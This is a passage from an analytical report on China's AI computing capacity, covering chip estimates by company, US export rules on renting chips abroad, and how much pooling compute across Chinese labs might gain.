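The 128,000 for training comes from a separate calculation, which the flaw doesn't affect. Corvino started with DeepSeek's statement that its V3 model took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chip, and multiplied that figure by 1.5, suspecting that Chinese labs understate their compute. Corvino then guessed how many such runs China carries out each year, allowing for several at each of five large companies (ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent) and adding ten mid-sized labs, five state or military organisations, and models for video, images and self-driving cars. The total was about 298 million H100e-hours a year, or roughly 71 runs the size of the adjusted V3 figure. If each training chip works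 four months a year and is busy 80% of that time, it provides 2,336 hours, and 298 million ÷ 2,336 is about 128,000.

This number could easily be off by a factor of two. If the clusters trained for eight months a year, 64,000 chips would do the same work. But the number could also be too low, because only about 50 million of the 298 million hours are a separate allowance for research, whereas Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Chinese flagship models have also passed 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice the size of V3.

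Demand has also grown quickly since the estimate. By November 2026, Tencent's WorkBuddy assistant alone was processing more than 100 trillion tokens a day, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc*. Corvino's figures for casual chatbot users suggest that one H100e can handle about 300 million tokens a day. At that rate, WorkBuddy would need over 300,000 H100e, more than the estimate for all Chinese inference. The real number is probably lower, because AI agents resend much of the same text at every step, and servers can store and reuse it with little computation.

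Four in five Chinese chips could be idle while Alibaba's model chief complains of a shortage, because many of the idle chips may belong to someone else or be the wrong kind. Corvino notes that training takes China's best chips, such as H800s and smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, so a country with enough compute for inference can still be short of it for training.

### Comparison with OpenAI

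Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That is over 60% of ChinaTalk's total for all of China, which includes chips used for surveillance cameras and shopping recommendations. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000.

The difference in training is larger. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference and half for research and development, which would leave roughly 870,000 H100e for research and development at the end of the year. That is almost seven times Corvino's figure for training in all of China. The ratio is approximate because the OpenAI figure includes all of its experiments and Corvino probably counted too few Chinese ones.

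A typical leading Chinese lab has an estimated 110,000 or so H100e for all purposes. This figure is OpenAI's 1.74 million divided by 16, because the Institute for Progress found that top American labs can use about 16 times as much compute as leading Chinese ones. ByteDance probably has several times the estimate, and most start-ups have less.

### What is known about each company

Capital spending is the best public clue to how much compute a company owns. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, forecast that Chinese companies would spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026. That is about twice as much as in 2025 but only 15% to 20% of American spending.

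It isn't entirely clear whose spending the 932 billion covers. Rhodium attributes it to 13 listed companies: Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu; Huawei and the three state telecoms operators; Zhipu and MiniMax; and four data-centre operators. But Rhodium also says that ByteDance's plan added more to the year's growth than any other, so the total probably includes ByteDance, which is private and not on the list. Moonshot and DeepSeek, which are also private, don't appear.

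Spending is an imperfect measure of compute even for the companies that report it, because it leaves out rented capacity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Chinese internet companies rely on state-backed data centres as much as on their own, which may be one reason the top American cloud companies outspend the four largest Chinese firms by about eight to one. If so, the spending gap overstates the gap in compute.

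**ByteDance** leads on every available measure. It bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported in May that the company had raised its spending plan and set aside a larger share for Chinese chips. By September it was considering spending as much as $70 billion in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia's second-largest in 2026*. Nobody outside the company knows how it divides this between its Seed lab, which trains its models, and TikTok, its Chinese apps and its cloud customers.

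**Alibaba** makes some of its own chips and has more access to overseas data centres than Tencent, which helped it keep spending in 2025 when others couldn't buy enough chips. The number of chips it rents abroad is not public.

**Tencent** suffered most visibly from the shortage. Rhodium found that its capital spending trended lower in 2025 because it struggled to get AI chips. Spending recovered in 2026, to 84.7 billion yuan in the first half and 81.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with about 79 billion in all of 2025. Tencent also prepaid for a lot of compute, which its accounts record separately. The Standard reported that Tencent's free cash flow in the third quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan and would have been plus 16.9 billion without these prepayments. They therefore totaled 86 billion yuan, more than that quarter's capital spending.

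**Moonshot** combined computing capacity from several cloud providers to develop Kimi K3, according to Semafor. Published reports don't include the providers' names or the number of chips they supplied.

**DeepSeek** hasn't disclosed how many Nvidia chips it has. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* mentions a late-2025 report that DeepSeek was also training on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. Even less information is available about **Zhipu** and **MiniMax**, beyond Zhipu's work with Huawei on training systems and the MiniMax founder's complaint that a lack of compute held back M4.

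| Developer | Main sources of compute | Most important unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | Own data centres in China, rented clusters in South-east Asia | Share available to the Seed lab |
| Alibaba | Own cloud, in-house T-Head chips, overseas data centres | Number of chips rented abroad |
| Tencent | Own cloud, large advance purchases of compute | Share left for training its Hy models |
| DeepSeek | Nvidia chips bought before the bans, Huawei chips for inference | Size of the stock |
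| Moonshot | Several cloud providers, preferably overseas | Number of chips and names of providers |
| Zhipu | Nvidia and Huawei chips | Split between owned and rented chips |
| MiniMax | Not public | Nearly everything |

The national total has also changed since ChinaTalk's count, which left out pending orders for Nvidia's H200. In January 2026, according to The Decoder, Beijing approved imports of more than 400,000 of these chips for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Shipments began in August. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so the full order would nearly double the 460,000 H100e that China had bought legally.

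### The effective number of firms

The effective number of firms accounts for how evenly developers divide the compute, which a simple head count does not. Seven developers would be close to a single pooled effort if one were large and six were tiny, but much more divided if all seven were equal. The effective number is one divided by the sum of the firms' squared shares. With five equal firms, each share is 0.2 and each square is 0.04, so the squares add up to 0.2, and 1 ÷ 0.2 is 5. When the shares are unequal, the effective number is smaller than the head count because squaring gives more weight to the large firms.

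Nobody knows the Chinese shares, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose seven developers hold 35%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 8%, 7% and 5% of the compute available for training. The squares of these shares add up to 0.2088, so the effective number of developers is 1 ÷ 0.2088, or about 4.8. Compute is then about as concentrated as it would be among five equal firms. If the leader held 50% and the others 15%, 10%, 8%, 7%, 5% and 5%, the effective number would fall to 3.3.

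Epoch AI estimates that the five American labs it covers had about 6.13 million H100e between them at the end of 2025, with shares of 28%, 26%, 19%, 16% and 10%. The same formula gives an effective number of 4.5, so American frontier compute is about as divided as in the first invented Chinese split, and China is not unusual in having several labs of uneven size. Chinese labs have much less compute to divide, however. If the seven had all of the 128,000 H100e that Corvino infers for training, the largest would have about 45,000 under the first invented split and the smallest 6,400.

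### Renting abroad and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies rented chips abroad because of a gap in American law. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that the rule did not expressly cover chips that a Chinese company only rented. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

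ByteDance, for example, had been leasing Nvidia H100 servers in Malaysia since February 2025 from Aolani Cloud, a South-east Asian company with Singaporean investors. In 2026 the two companies planned a much larger cluster of about 36,000 Blackwell B200 chips, with hardware costing more than $2.5 billion. Aolani kept ownership of the chips, which stayed in Malaysia, and ByteDance used them from there. A B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the cluster would hold around 90,000 H100e, or 70% of Corvino's figure for all Chinese training.

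The new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and closes much of this route. It requires a licence when advanced chips in a data centre outside the United States give Chinese companies more than 12 million points of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of a chip's speed. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. The limit applies to the combined use of all a data centre's Chinese customers, and BIS adds up separate data centres that operate as one, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The planned Aolani cluster would be about 120 times the limit.

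A training run the size of DeepSeek's R1, which is small by the standards of late 2026, would take 750 H100s about two months at full speed. A developer could still rent small blocks of chips in many unconnected data centres. These would be enough for experiments and much of post-training, but not for pre-training a flagship model, which needs thousands of chips on one fast network. A Chinese company also can't avoid the licence requirement by having someone else use the chips to train models for it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

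One exception is for systems that only recommend products or content to users, which don't need a licence if the exporter reports them. This helps companies such as ByteDance with their apps but not with their language models. Chinese companies can also still lease data centres inside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*.

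The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service. It had backed a bill in Congress that would let it regulate such sales, but the bill hasn't passed. WilmerHale therefore considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS now says that supplying compute to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023, which puts data centres at legal risk for past business too.

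Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS will consider each request separately. ChinaTalk counts roughly one million rented H100e, more than a third of its total, and nobody can say how much of that Chinese companies will lose until BIS decides the first cases.

### Which developers the rule hits hardest

Moonshot is the most exposed to losing overseas compute. It rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, a person familiar with the company told Reuters in a story The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If it loses all overseas access, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 may not arrive until around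 the middle of 2027. The source said compute available in China could not make up the difference. Moonshot has since looked for capacity in Europe, where the same rule applies, and reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

Alibaba also depends heavily on overseas data centres, according to Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). But unlike Moonshot, Alibaba has its own cloud and chips to fall back on. DeepSeek is probably the least exposed of the seven, since it has trained its models in China.

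Zhipu's case is harder to interpret. Its next flagship, the roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release. A source blamed this partly on American companies' defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks blocking distillation slows the post-training behind intermediate releases, while limits on renting chips hurt the large pre-training runs behind flagships.

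The internet companies can absorb the loss more easily, but they are also changing their plans. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. According to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*, Tencent told investors that its next model would take longer to train, but that its cloud income was safe because WorkBuddy and its paid models can run on Chinese chips. So the rule hurts training, where Chinese developers already had the least compute, more than inference.

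### Clusters of Chinese chips

The largest Chinese-chip site with a public estimate is in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap renewable power and a cool climate. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) uses satellite images and cooling equipment to estimate the site's computing power at 123,000 H100e, or about 160,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips at the conversion rate in ChinaTalk's count. ByteDance may own and use the chips. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027. The site's computers now use 0.22 gigawatts. ByteDance is in early talks about another 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity in the city, and DeepSeek is developing a data centre of about 1 gigawatt there, according to Ekonomim's *TikTok’un sahibi ByteDance’tan Çin’de dev yatırım*.

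Chip counts alone can make clusters seem more powerful than they are. Global Times reported that the chipmaker Moore Threads and JD Cloud, part of the online retailer JD.com, are planning a cluster of 100,000 Chinese GPUs. ChinaTalk counts 25,000 of Moore Threads' earlier chips as only 3,750 H100 equivalents (H100e). At that rate the new cluster would equal 15,000 H100e, though newer chips are probably faster. The 8,192 Ascend chips on which China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview equal about 6,300 H100e.

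Chinese chips have also been harder to train on. In 2025 DeepSeek tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers for its next flagship model, found the results unacceptable and switched to Nvidia for some of the training, according to Mint. More runs have succeeded since. Besides Meituan's run on 50,000 Chinese chips, ByteDance has pre-trained its open Seed-OSS models on domestic hardware, Global Times reported. China Telecom and Huawei had to adapt both their software and the design of their model to the Ascend chip, which raised training speed by 15% to 30%.

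Chip supply is also limited because Chinese factories can't keep up with demand and American restrictions make it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories in Taiwan and South Korea. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has suspended some advanced orders, according to The Straits Times. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance will therefore bid for the same scarce chips as the start-ups that have lost the computing power they rented abroad.

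Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Chan expects the gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term. He says that developers that have already adapted to Chinese chips will have a head start, and that the industry may eventually become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

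## What pooling compute could mean and how much it would gain

Every Chinese lab is short of chips, so combining their supplies looks like an obvious remedy. Pooling means managing several developers' compute under one plan. It could take at least five forms, from a full merger to an agreement to share results. They differ in what the firms would give up and how much compute each form would free.

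### Five forms of pooling

The most complete form of pooling is a merger, in which several developers would become one company or one national project, with one staff, one stock of chips and one list of models to train. The owners would have to sell, or the state would have to override them, and someone would have to choose which projects to close.

A smaller step would be for the labs to stay separate and take turns on one very large training cluster. Labs don't train flagship models all year, and ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese demand assumes that a training chip is in use four months in twelve. At that rate, three labs could share a cluster three times as large as any of them could afford alone. They would need thousands of chips of the same type on one fast network, a schedule, and a way to keep their data and model weights secret from each other. After its turn, each lab would wait eight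 months for the next one, longer than the six months Moonshot has been leaving between major releases.

The government could also leave the firms as they are and decide which of them gets the chips. It would need to control chip imports, factory output and rentals, and to have a reliable list of who owns which chips. Beijing already has some of this power, since it decides which companies may import Nvidia's H200.

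Firms could share a base model, which one developer or a consortium would pre-train and each firm would post-train into its own version. Smaller Chinese companies already work this way when they build on Qwen or DeepSeek. Frontier developers would have to agree on the model's size, design, training data and release date, and most would end up with a model suited to another company's chips.

Shared research is the lightest form of pooling. Firms would keep their chips, as they would with a shared base model, and tell each other what their experiments had found, including the failures, which companies seldom publish. This would save compute by avoiding repeated work. Chinese labs already share some of their research by releasing models with detailed technical reports.

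### Why the chips don't simply add up

H100 equivalents (H100e) measure arithmetic speed, but a training run needs more than that. The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that Chinese companies would have about 4.6 million H100e by the end of the year, according to Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026). That total includes about 1.7 million H100e from Chinese-made chips, 1 million from smuggled chips, 1 million in rented data centres abroad and 850,000 from legal imports. A single pool would therefore have to combine several makes of chip at many sites in more than one country.

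Training a model on a mix of chip brands wastes speed. In ordinary training, every chip works on its share of a batch, then waits for the slowest to finish. Suppose a developer has 1,000 fast chips and adds 1,000 that are half as fast. If each chip gets an equal share, the fast ones spend half their time waiting, and the mixed cluster does no more work than the fast chips did alone. Engineers can give the slow chips smaller shares, which in theory would make the cluster 50% faster than the fast chips alone. But the chips also differ in memory, in the number formats they handle well and in software. Nvidia's chips run on its CUDA software and Huawei's on CANN. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its code from CUDA to CANN.

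Nvidia and Chinese chips won't be interchangeable soon. Huawei doesn't plan to make a chip that matches Nvidia's H200 until the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest, according to the Institute for Progress. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. A sensible pool would probably use Nvidia chips for pre-training and Chinese chips for inference and the many separate attempts that post-training needs. This split would be useful, but the pre-training cluster would have much less compute than the national total.

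More servers also don't help if each one is too small for the model. Developers try to fit a model within one server or rack, where the links between chips are fastest. A server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, roughly enough for a trillion parameters at one byte each. Nvidia's newer racks, which American rules keep out of China, join 72 chips and have more than ten times that memory. Ten thousand extra eight-chip servers would let a developer serve a trillion-parameter model to more users, but would be a poor way to run a model ten times larger.

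Distance is the next obstacle, because the chips have to average their adjustments after each batch. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's flagship, one adjustment per parameter at 16-bit precision comes to 3.2 terabytes, which would take more than four minutes to send over a line that carries 100 gigabits a second. If a batch takes ten seconds to compute, two sites that did this after every batch would spend nearly all their time waiting. A company with a fast enough private network can avoid the problem. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several of its own data centres, averaging adjustments after every batch.

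Newer methods reduce the traffic. In DiLoCo, each site trains a complete copy of the model on its own for many batches, then the sites exchange only the total change. Google DeepMind's improved version, Streaming DiLoCo, lets the sites keep computing while they communicate and sends numbers at 4-bit precision, as the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) described in *Import AI 398*. In the example above, 4-bit precision would cut each exchange to 0.8 terabytes, which would take 64 seconds to send. If the sites exchanged once every 100 batches, or about every 17 minutes, the line would be idle more than 90% of the time.

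Slow links are therefore no longer a complete barrier, but nobody has shown publicly that the method works at the size of a flagship model. DeepMind's models trained this way scored about as well as ordinary ones, but the largest had 4 billion parameters, one four-hundredth of DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion. Copies of a model drift apart when they train separately, and the problem gets worse as more sites join. Each site still needs enough well-connected chips to hold and train a whole copy, so the method suits a few large data centres better than thousands of scattered servers. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, mentions reports that Chinese developers already train across data centres, but Harithas thinks the approach still needs technical breakthroughs.

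Legal limits would keep some of the best chips out of a pooled project. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models on Nvidia chips in South-east Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A Chinese state project couldn't bring those chips to China, and the American rule of November 2026 would make it hard to join them into one system abroad.

### The argument for pooling

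The case for pooling rests on the idea that one large project beats several small ones. Harithas writes that "National compute totals are not what matter; concentrated capabilities are." The argument has four premises:

1. Advanced chips are scarce in China, so no lab can simply buy its way to American scale.
2. Developers with more compute build better models.
3. Separate labs use much of their compute to repeat each other's work.
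4. One organisation would use the combined chips at least as well as several organisations do now.

If all four are true, a pooled project would build a better model than any Chinese lab can build alone.

The first premise is well supported. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Individual American technology giants have a larger stock of advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But labs have few chips partly because other users have many. Even in the United States, most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. State allocation could bring in chips that a merger of the labs would not, such as those used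 for video recommendations or surveillance, although many of them are the wrong kind for training.

The second premise is true on average, but not in every case. Epoch AI considers compute the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. More compute allows larger training runs and more experiments, and some inventions, including the transformer design behind today's language models, save more compute the larger the run is. But Epoch AI also suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and ByteDance's Doubao Pro were inefficient for their size. ByteDance probably has more compute than any other Chinese developer, yet Moonshot, which rents its training compute, has the highest-scoring Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index.

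Most of a lab's development compute goes to research, so repeated work could waste the most there. *How open model ecosystems compound* (Lambert, 2026) cites two estimates that about 80% of the compute for developing a model goes to research and only about 20% to the final training run. One is from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit that documented how it built its open model Olmo 3, and the other is from Epoch AI. Both have wide error margins. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* relies on documents that MiniMax and Zhipu published when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It has only three data points, and the two Chinese companies' figures end in mid-2025 and September 2025.

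Suppose five equal labs each have 100 units of development compute and, in line with the 80% figure, use 80 for research and 20 for a final training run. If they trained one shared model of the same size instead of five, they would save at most 80 of their combined 500 units, or 16%, plus whatever they would have used on experiments for their own base models. Now suppose half of each lab's research consists of experiments that the other four also run. If the labs shared their results, they could run those experiments once, using 40 units instead of 200. That would save 160 units, or 32%, which is twice the saving on final runs, without transferring any chips between labs.

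The third premise depends on how much of the labs' research overlaps, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, although they can read what other labs publish. They may be repeating work that a merger would end, or each lab may have to run its own experiments because a method that works on one company's chips, data and software may fail on another's. Lambert gives the second reason to explain why Chinese labs don't share a single base model. He says building the best model now means fitting hardware, data and infrastructure together while all three keep changing. An overlap of one half is therefore a guess, and it may be too high. Lambert still thinks a consortium for open models would be far more efficient, and that it may become the only affordable way for open models to compete at the frontier.

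The fourth premise is the weakest. One organisation could keep its chips busier than several do by moving them between projects as needed. It would also bring the researchers together, though extra staff may add little without extra chips. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* models a thousandfold increase in top researchers with no increase in compute. In this model, progress becomes only about 25 times faster, because the researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

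Pooling is risky because a single plan can be wrong. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a flagship model on Chinese chips in 2025 didn't stall Chinese AI, because other labs kept releasing models. If a national project had made DeepSeek's choice for everyone, no other lab would have been left to carry on. A well-run project could protect itself by testing several designs on a small scale before committing. Separate labs get that protection without anyone planning it, and Epoch AI notes that a shortage of compute also pushes them towards riskier ideas that save compute.

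### How many months pooling could gain

The Institute for Progress's estimate, which ChinaTalk reports, can be used to convert extra compute into time gained. If a sixteenfold compute advantage (four doublings) is worth about 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. A lab that gets *k* times as much compute would gain about 3.25 × log₂(*k*) months.

If five equal labs merged, the new lab would have five times as much compute as each had before. That is 2.32 doublings, which at 3.25 months per doubling is a gain of about 7.5 months. If one lab already held 40% of the compute, a merger would give it only 2.5 times as much, and the gain would be 4.3 months. The larger the biggest lab's share, the less it gains from absorbing the others.

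The same formula gives rough values for other forms of pooling:

| Change | Compute available to a lab | Gain in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five equal labs merge | 5 times as much | 7.5 |
| A lab with 35% absorbs the others | 2.9 times | 4.9 |
| A lab with 40% absorbs the others | 2.5 times | 4.3 |
| Five equal labs share research, half of which overlapped | 1.5 times | 1.8 |
| Five equal labs share one base model of the same size | 1.2 times | 0.8 |
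| The state gives one typical leading lab half of China's AI chips | 13 times | 12 |

The last row uses ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e for the end of 2025 and the rough figure of 110,000 for a typical leading lab. State allocation could in theory pool more compute than any merger of labs, because most of China's chips are outside the labs. But it would take chips from shopping sites, factories and the military. The total also includes chips rented abroad.

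The institute's figure of 3.25 months per doubling is uncertain. It can be checked against Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which finds that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Suppose two labs know the same methods and one has half the compute. If neither lab's compute grows, the smaller one has to wait for better software to halve the compute it needs, which takes 4.6 months at that pace. If both labs' compute also quadruples every year, the wait falls to 2.6 months. Merging five equal labs would therefore gain them between 6 and 11 months. The institute's 3.25 months lies between the two waits and is consistent with frontier compute roughly doubling every year.

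Several things would make the real gain smaller:

- Some chips couldn't join. If 40% of them were the wrong make or in the wrong place, the merged lab would have three times one lab's compute, and the gain would fall from 7.5 months to 5.2.
- The labs already learn from each other. If they already shared the half of their research that overlaps, a merger would add only 5.7 months. CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security, describes another channel, in which one Chinese lab distils an American model and others then distil from the Chinese one.
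- Distillation would help less. The institute estimates that it closes about half of the 13-month gap, which 80,000 Hours compares to having four times as many chips. After a merger of five equal labs, the gap due to compute would be about 5.5 months. If distillation again closed half, 2.7 months would remain, compared with 6.5 today. The visible gap would shrink by less than four months, because a lab close to the frontier has less to copy.
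- A merger would take time. Staff, data and software would have to move, and the new lab would then need a new training run. Epoch AI uses three months as a plausible length for one.
- American companies could concentrate their compute too. Every doubling at the leading American lab would cancel 3.25 months of the gain.

These losses can combine. If 40% of the chips couldn't be pooled and the labs already shared the overlapping half of their research, a merger would gain about 3.3 months, even before counting the effect on distillation.

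China could also gain from pooling only once. Harithas thinks China can gather enough smuggled, weakened and domestic chips to match the largest American clusters for a while. He expects this to stop working when a single model needs millions of chips, which some experts forecast for 2030.

### AI 2027's Centralized Development Zone

The best-known account of a pooled Chinese effort is *AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. In the scenario, China recognises the importance of AI in mid-2026, when it has about 12% of the world's AI compute and its best lab is about six months behind the American leader. The General Secretary then nationalises AI research.

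The project begins with a system for companies to share information. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent, a fictional version of China's leading lab, and share their methods, data and compute. They prepare to move to a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, which has a huge new data centre and secure housing. The collective uses almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone. The plan combines a merger, a shared cluster, state allocation and shared research.

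*Why America Wins*, from Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. Google alone had about 15%, while DeepSeek had barely 1%. If China pooled chips amounting to 10% of the world total in one project while American compute stayed scattered, the leading American company would have 15% to 20%. China would have gone from far behind to modestly behind. On that basis, the scenario gives the Americans a lead of three to six months.

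The Institute for Progress's rate gives a similar answer. A project with 10% of the world's compute would be 1.9 to 3.3 months behind one with 15% to 20%. Going from 1% to 10% would gain DeepSeek almost 11 months. Both calculations assume that the 10% works as well as a single American company's cluster, but a mixture of Huawei, older Nvidia and smuggled chips almost certainly wouldn't.

By December 2026, parts of the scenario's starting point had proved accurate. Live Trading News cites an Epoch AI figure of just over 14% for China's share of the world's compute, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate was about 10%. The scenario's six-month capability gap is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured. But the merger hasn't happened, and China's leading developers still decide separately what to train.

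No Chinese data centre with a public estimate comes close to the zone either. The Ulanqab site in Inner Mongolia has under 3% of the Institute for Progress's national total. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page. The state runs a national computing network, but it links existing data centres and has not merged any labs.

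China could in principle be hiding such a project. Harithas suggests that it could disguise large clusters as aluminium smelters or other energy-intensive industry, and that the US government might learn of a breakthrough only one or two years later. But half of 4.6 million H100e would need about 4 gigawatts at the Ulanqab site's efficiency, which would be hard to conceal in one place. Taking that many chips from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would also be hard to hide from their customers and investors.

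The missing zone doesn't count heavily against the AI Futures Project's wider forecast. The group deliberately assumed that China would centralise quickly and almost completely, to show that the United States would keep its lead even under assumptions that favoured China. The group also writes in *Why America Wins* that many researchers would quit if their government isolated them on a secure base and took away their phones, which is a reason to doubt that such a zone would work well.

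## Why the firms keep their compute separate

Two Chinese labs could pool their compute without a government order by signing a contract to share a cluster or train one base model together, and each would probably get a better model than it could build alone. The leading developers still train separately, largely because each attracts customers, investors and staff by having its own model.

### Owning the technology

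Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at Ai2, visited most of China's leading labs in the spring of 2026. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he describes a "technology ownership mentality" in which companies expect language models to be central to their future products and so want to build and control the models themselves. Meituan and Xiaomi train their own, while Lambert thinks similar American companies would buy the service. Such firms publish a general model, learn from outside developers who use it, and keep versions tuned for their own products in-house. They treat training data the same way. Researchers told Lambert that the data on sale in China was fairly poor and that it was often better to build the practice tasks for post-training themselves.

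A company that relies on a rival's open-weight model can keep using the weights it has downloaded, but the rival may not release the weights of the next version. Alibaba, for example, has offered its Qwen4-Max preview only by subscription.

But a firm can own a model without training it alone. Each member of a consortium could own the shared base model and tune private copies. miHoYo can afford to pre-train its own model, but it still started its game-playing models from Alibaba's Qwen. Lambert also spoke mostly to researchers, who he says often treat business questions as somebody else's problem. They know the labs' culture but may not know why a board approves a training budget.

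### Chips that earn money

A cloud provider makes money by renting out its chips, and a good model of its own brings customers to its cloud. In the quarter to June 2026, Alibaba Cloud's revenue from outside customers grew 45%, and sales of AI products reached an annual rate of 49.5 billion yuan, according to Quartr's *Alibaba Group Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026). Semafor reported in August that Alibaba and Tencent were bundling their models into workplace tools. ByteDance was merging the teams behind its business software and its chatbot.

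The start-ups also need their chips to make sales. Zhipu's share of revenue from running models in the cloud and charging for use rose from 15.2% in the first half of 2025 to 86.5% a year later, according to Caijing's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026). MiniMax's share from business customers, most of whom pay in the same way, rose from 30.3% to 63.4%, and in July its models processed 20 times as many tokens as in January. Supplying ordinary software to one more customer costs almost nothing, but every answer from a language model uses computing power and electricity. AI Proem's *Part II*, a newsletter article on Chinese AI companies, calls inference capacity the ceiling on revenue. A lab that lent its chips to a pool could therefore lose sales.

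This argument is stronger against pooling all chips than against pooling only the best training chips, because many Chinese chips are good enough for inference but poor for pre-training. A cloud provider could also rent a cluster to a consortium as profitably as to a single lab. And AI is still a small part of the largest firms' business. Alibaba's AI revenue of 49.5 billion yuan a year is less than 5% of the group's total.

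Price competition should make sharing costs more attractive, because companies that can charge very little for a model have good reason to split the cost of making it. DeepSeek set off a 92% fall in the price of model access in 2024, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026), and Semafor described another price war in August 2026.

### Customers and their data

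Some customers won't send their data to anyone else's servers, and Zhipu's main business in 2025 was installing models on those customers' own systems. China Innovation Watch puts the gross margin on that work at 59% in the first half of the year, while Zhipu's cloud business made a small gross loss. Customers who keep their data on their own systems might not trust a supplier that shared its systems with competitors.

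By the first half of 2026, however, installed models brought in only 13.5% of Zhipu's revenue. A training pool also wouldn't need customers' confidential files. Labs would find it harder to agree to share data on how people use their models, because they learn from it. Huxiu's *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026), a comparison of Zhipu and MiniMax on a Chinese business site, credits MiniMax's progress partly to feedback from its consumer apps.

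Foreign customers are probably a stronger reason to stay separate. MiniMax earned 60.8% of its revenue abroad in the first half of 2026, and Moonshot works with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, according to wallstreetONLINE's *50 Milliarden*. Zhipu was already on a US government restriction list in early 2025, and in June 2026 the US Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, according to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026). If Moonshot or MiniMax joined a pool with any of these three, American partners might decide the business was no longer worth the legal risk. Staying out doesn't free the start-ups from all American suspicion, since a White House official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia chips.

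### Competition for staff

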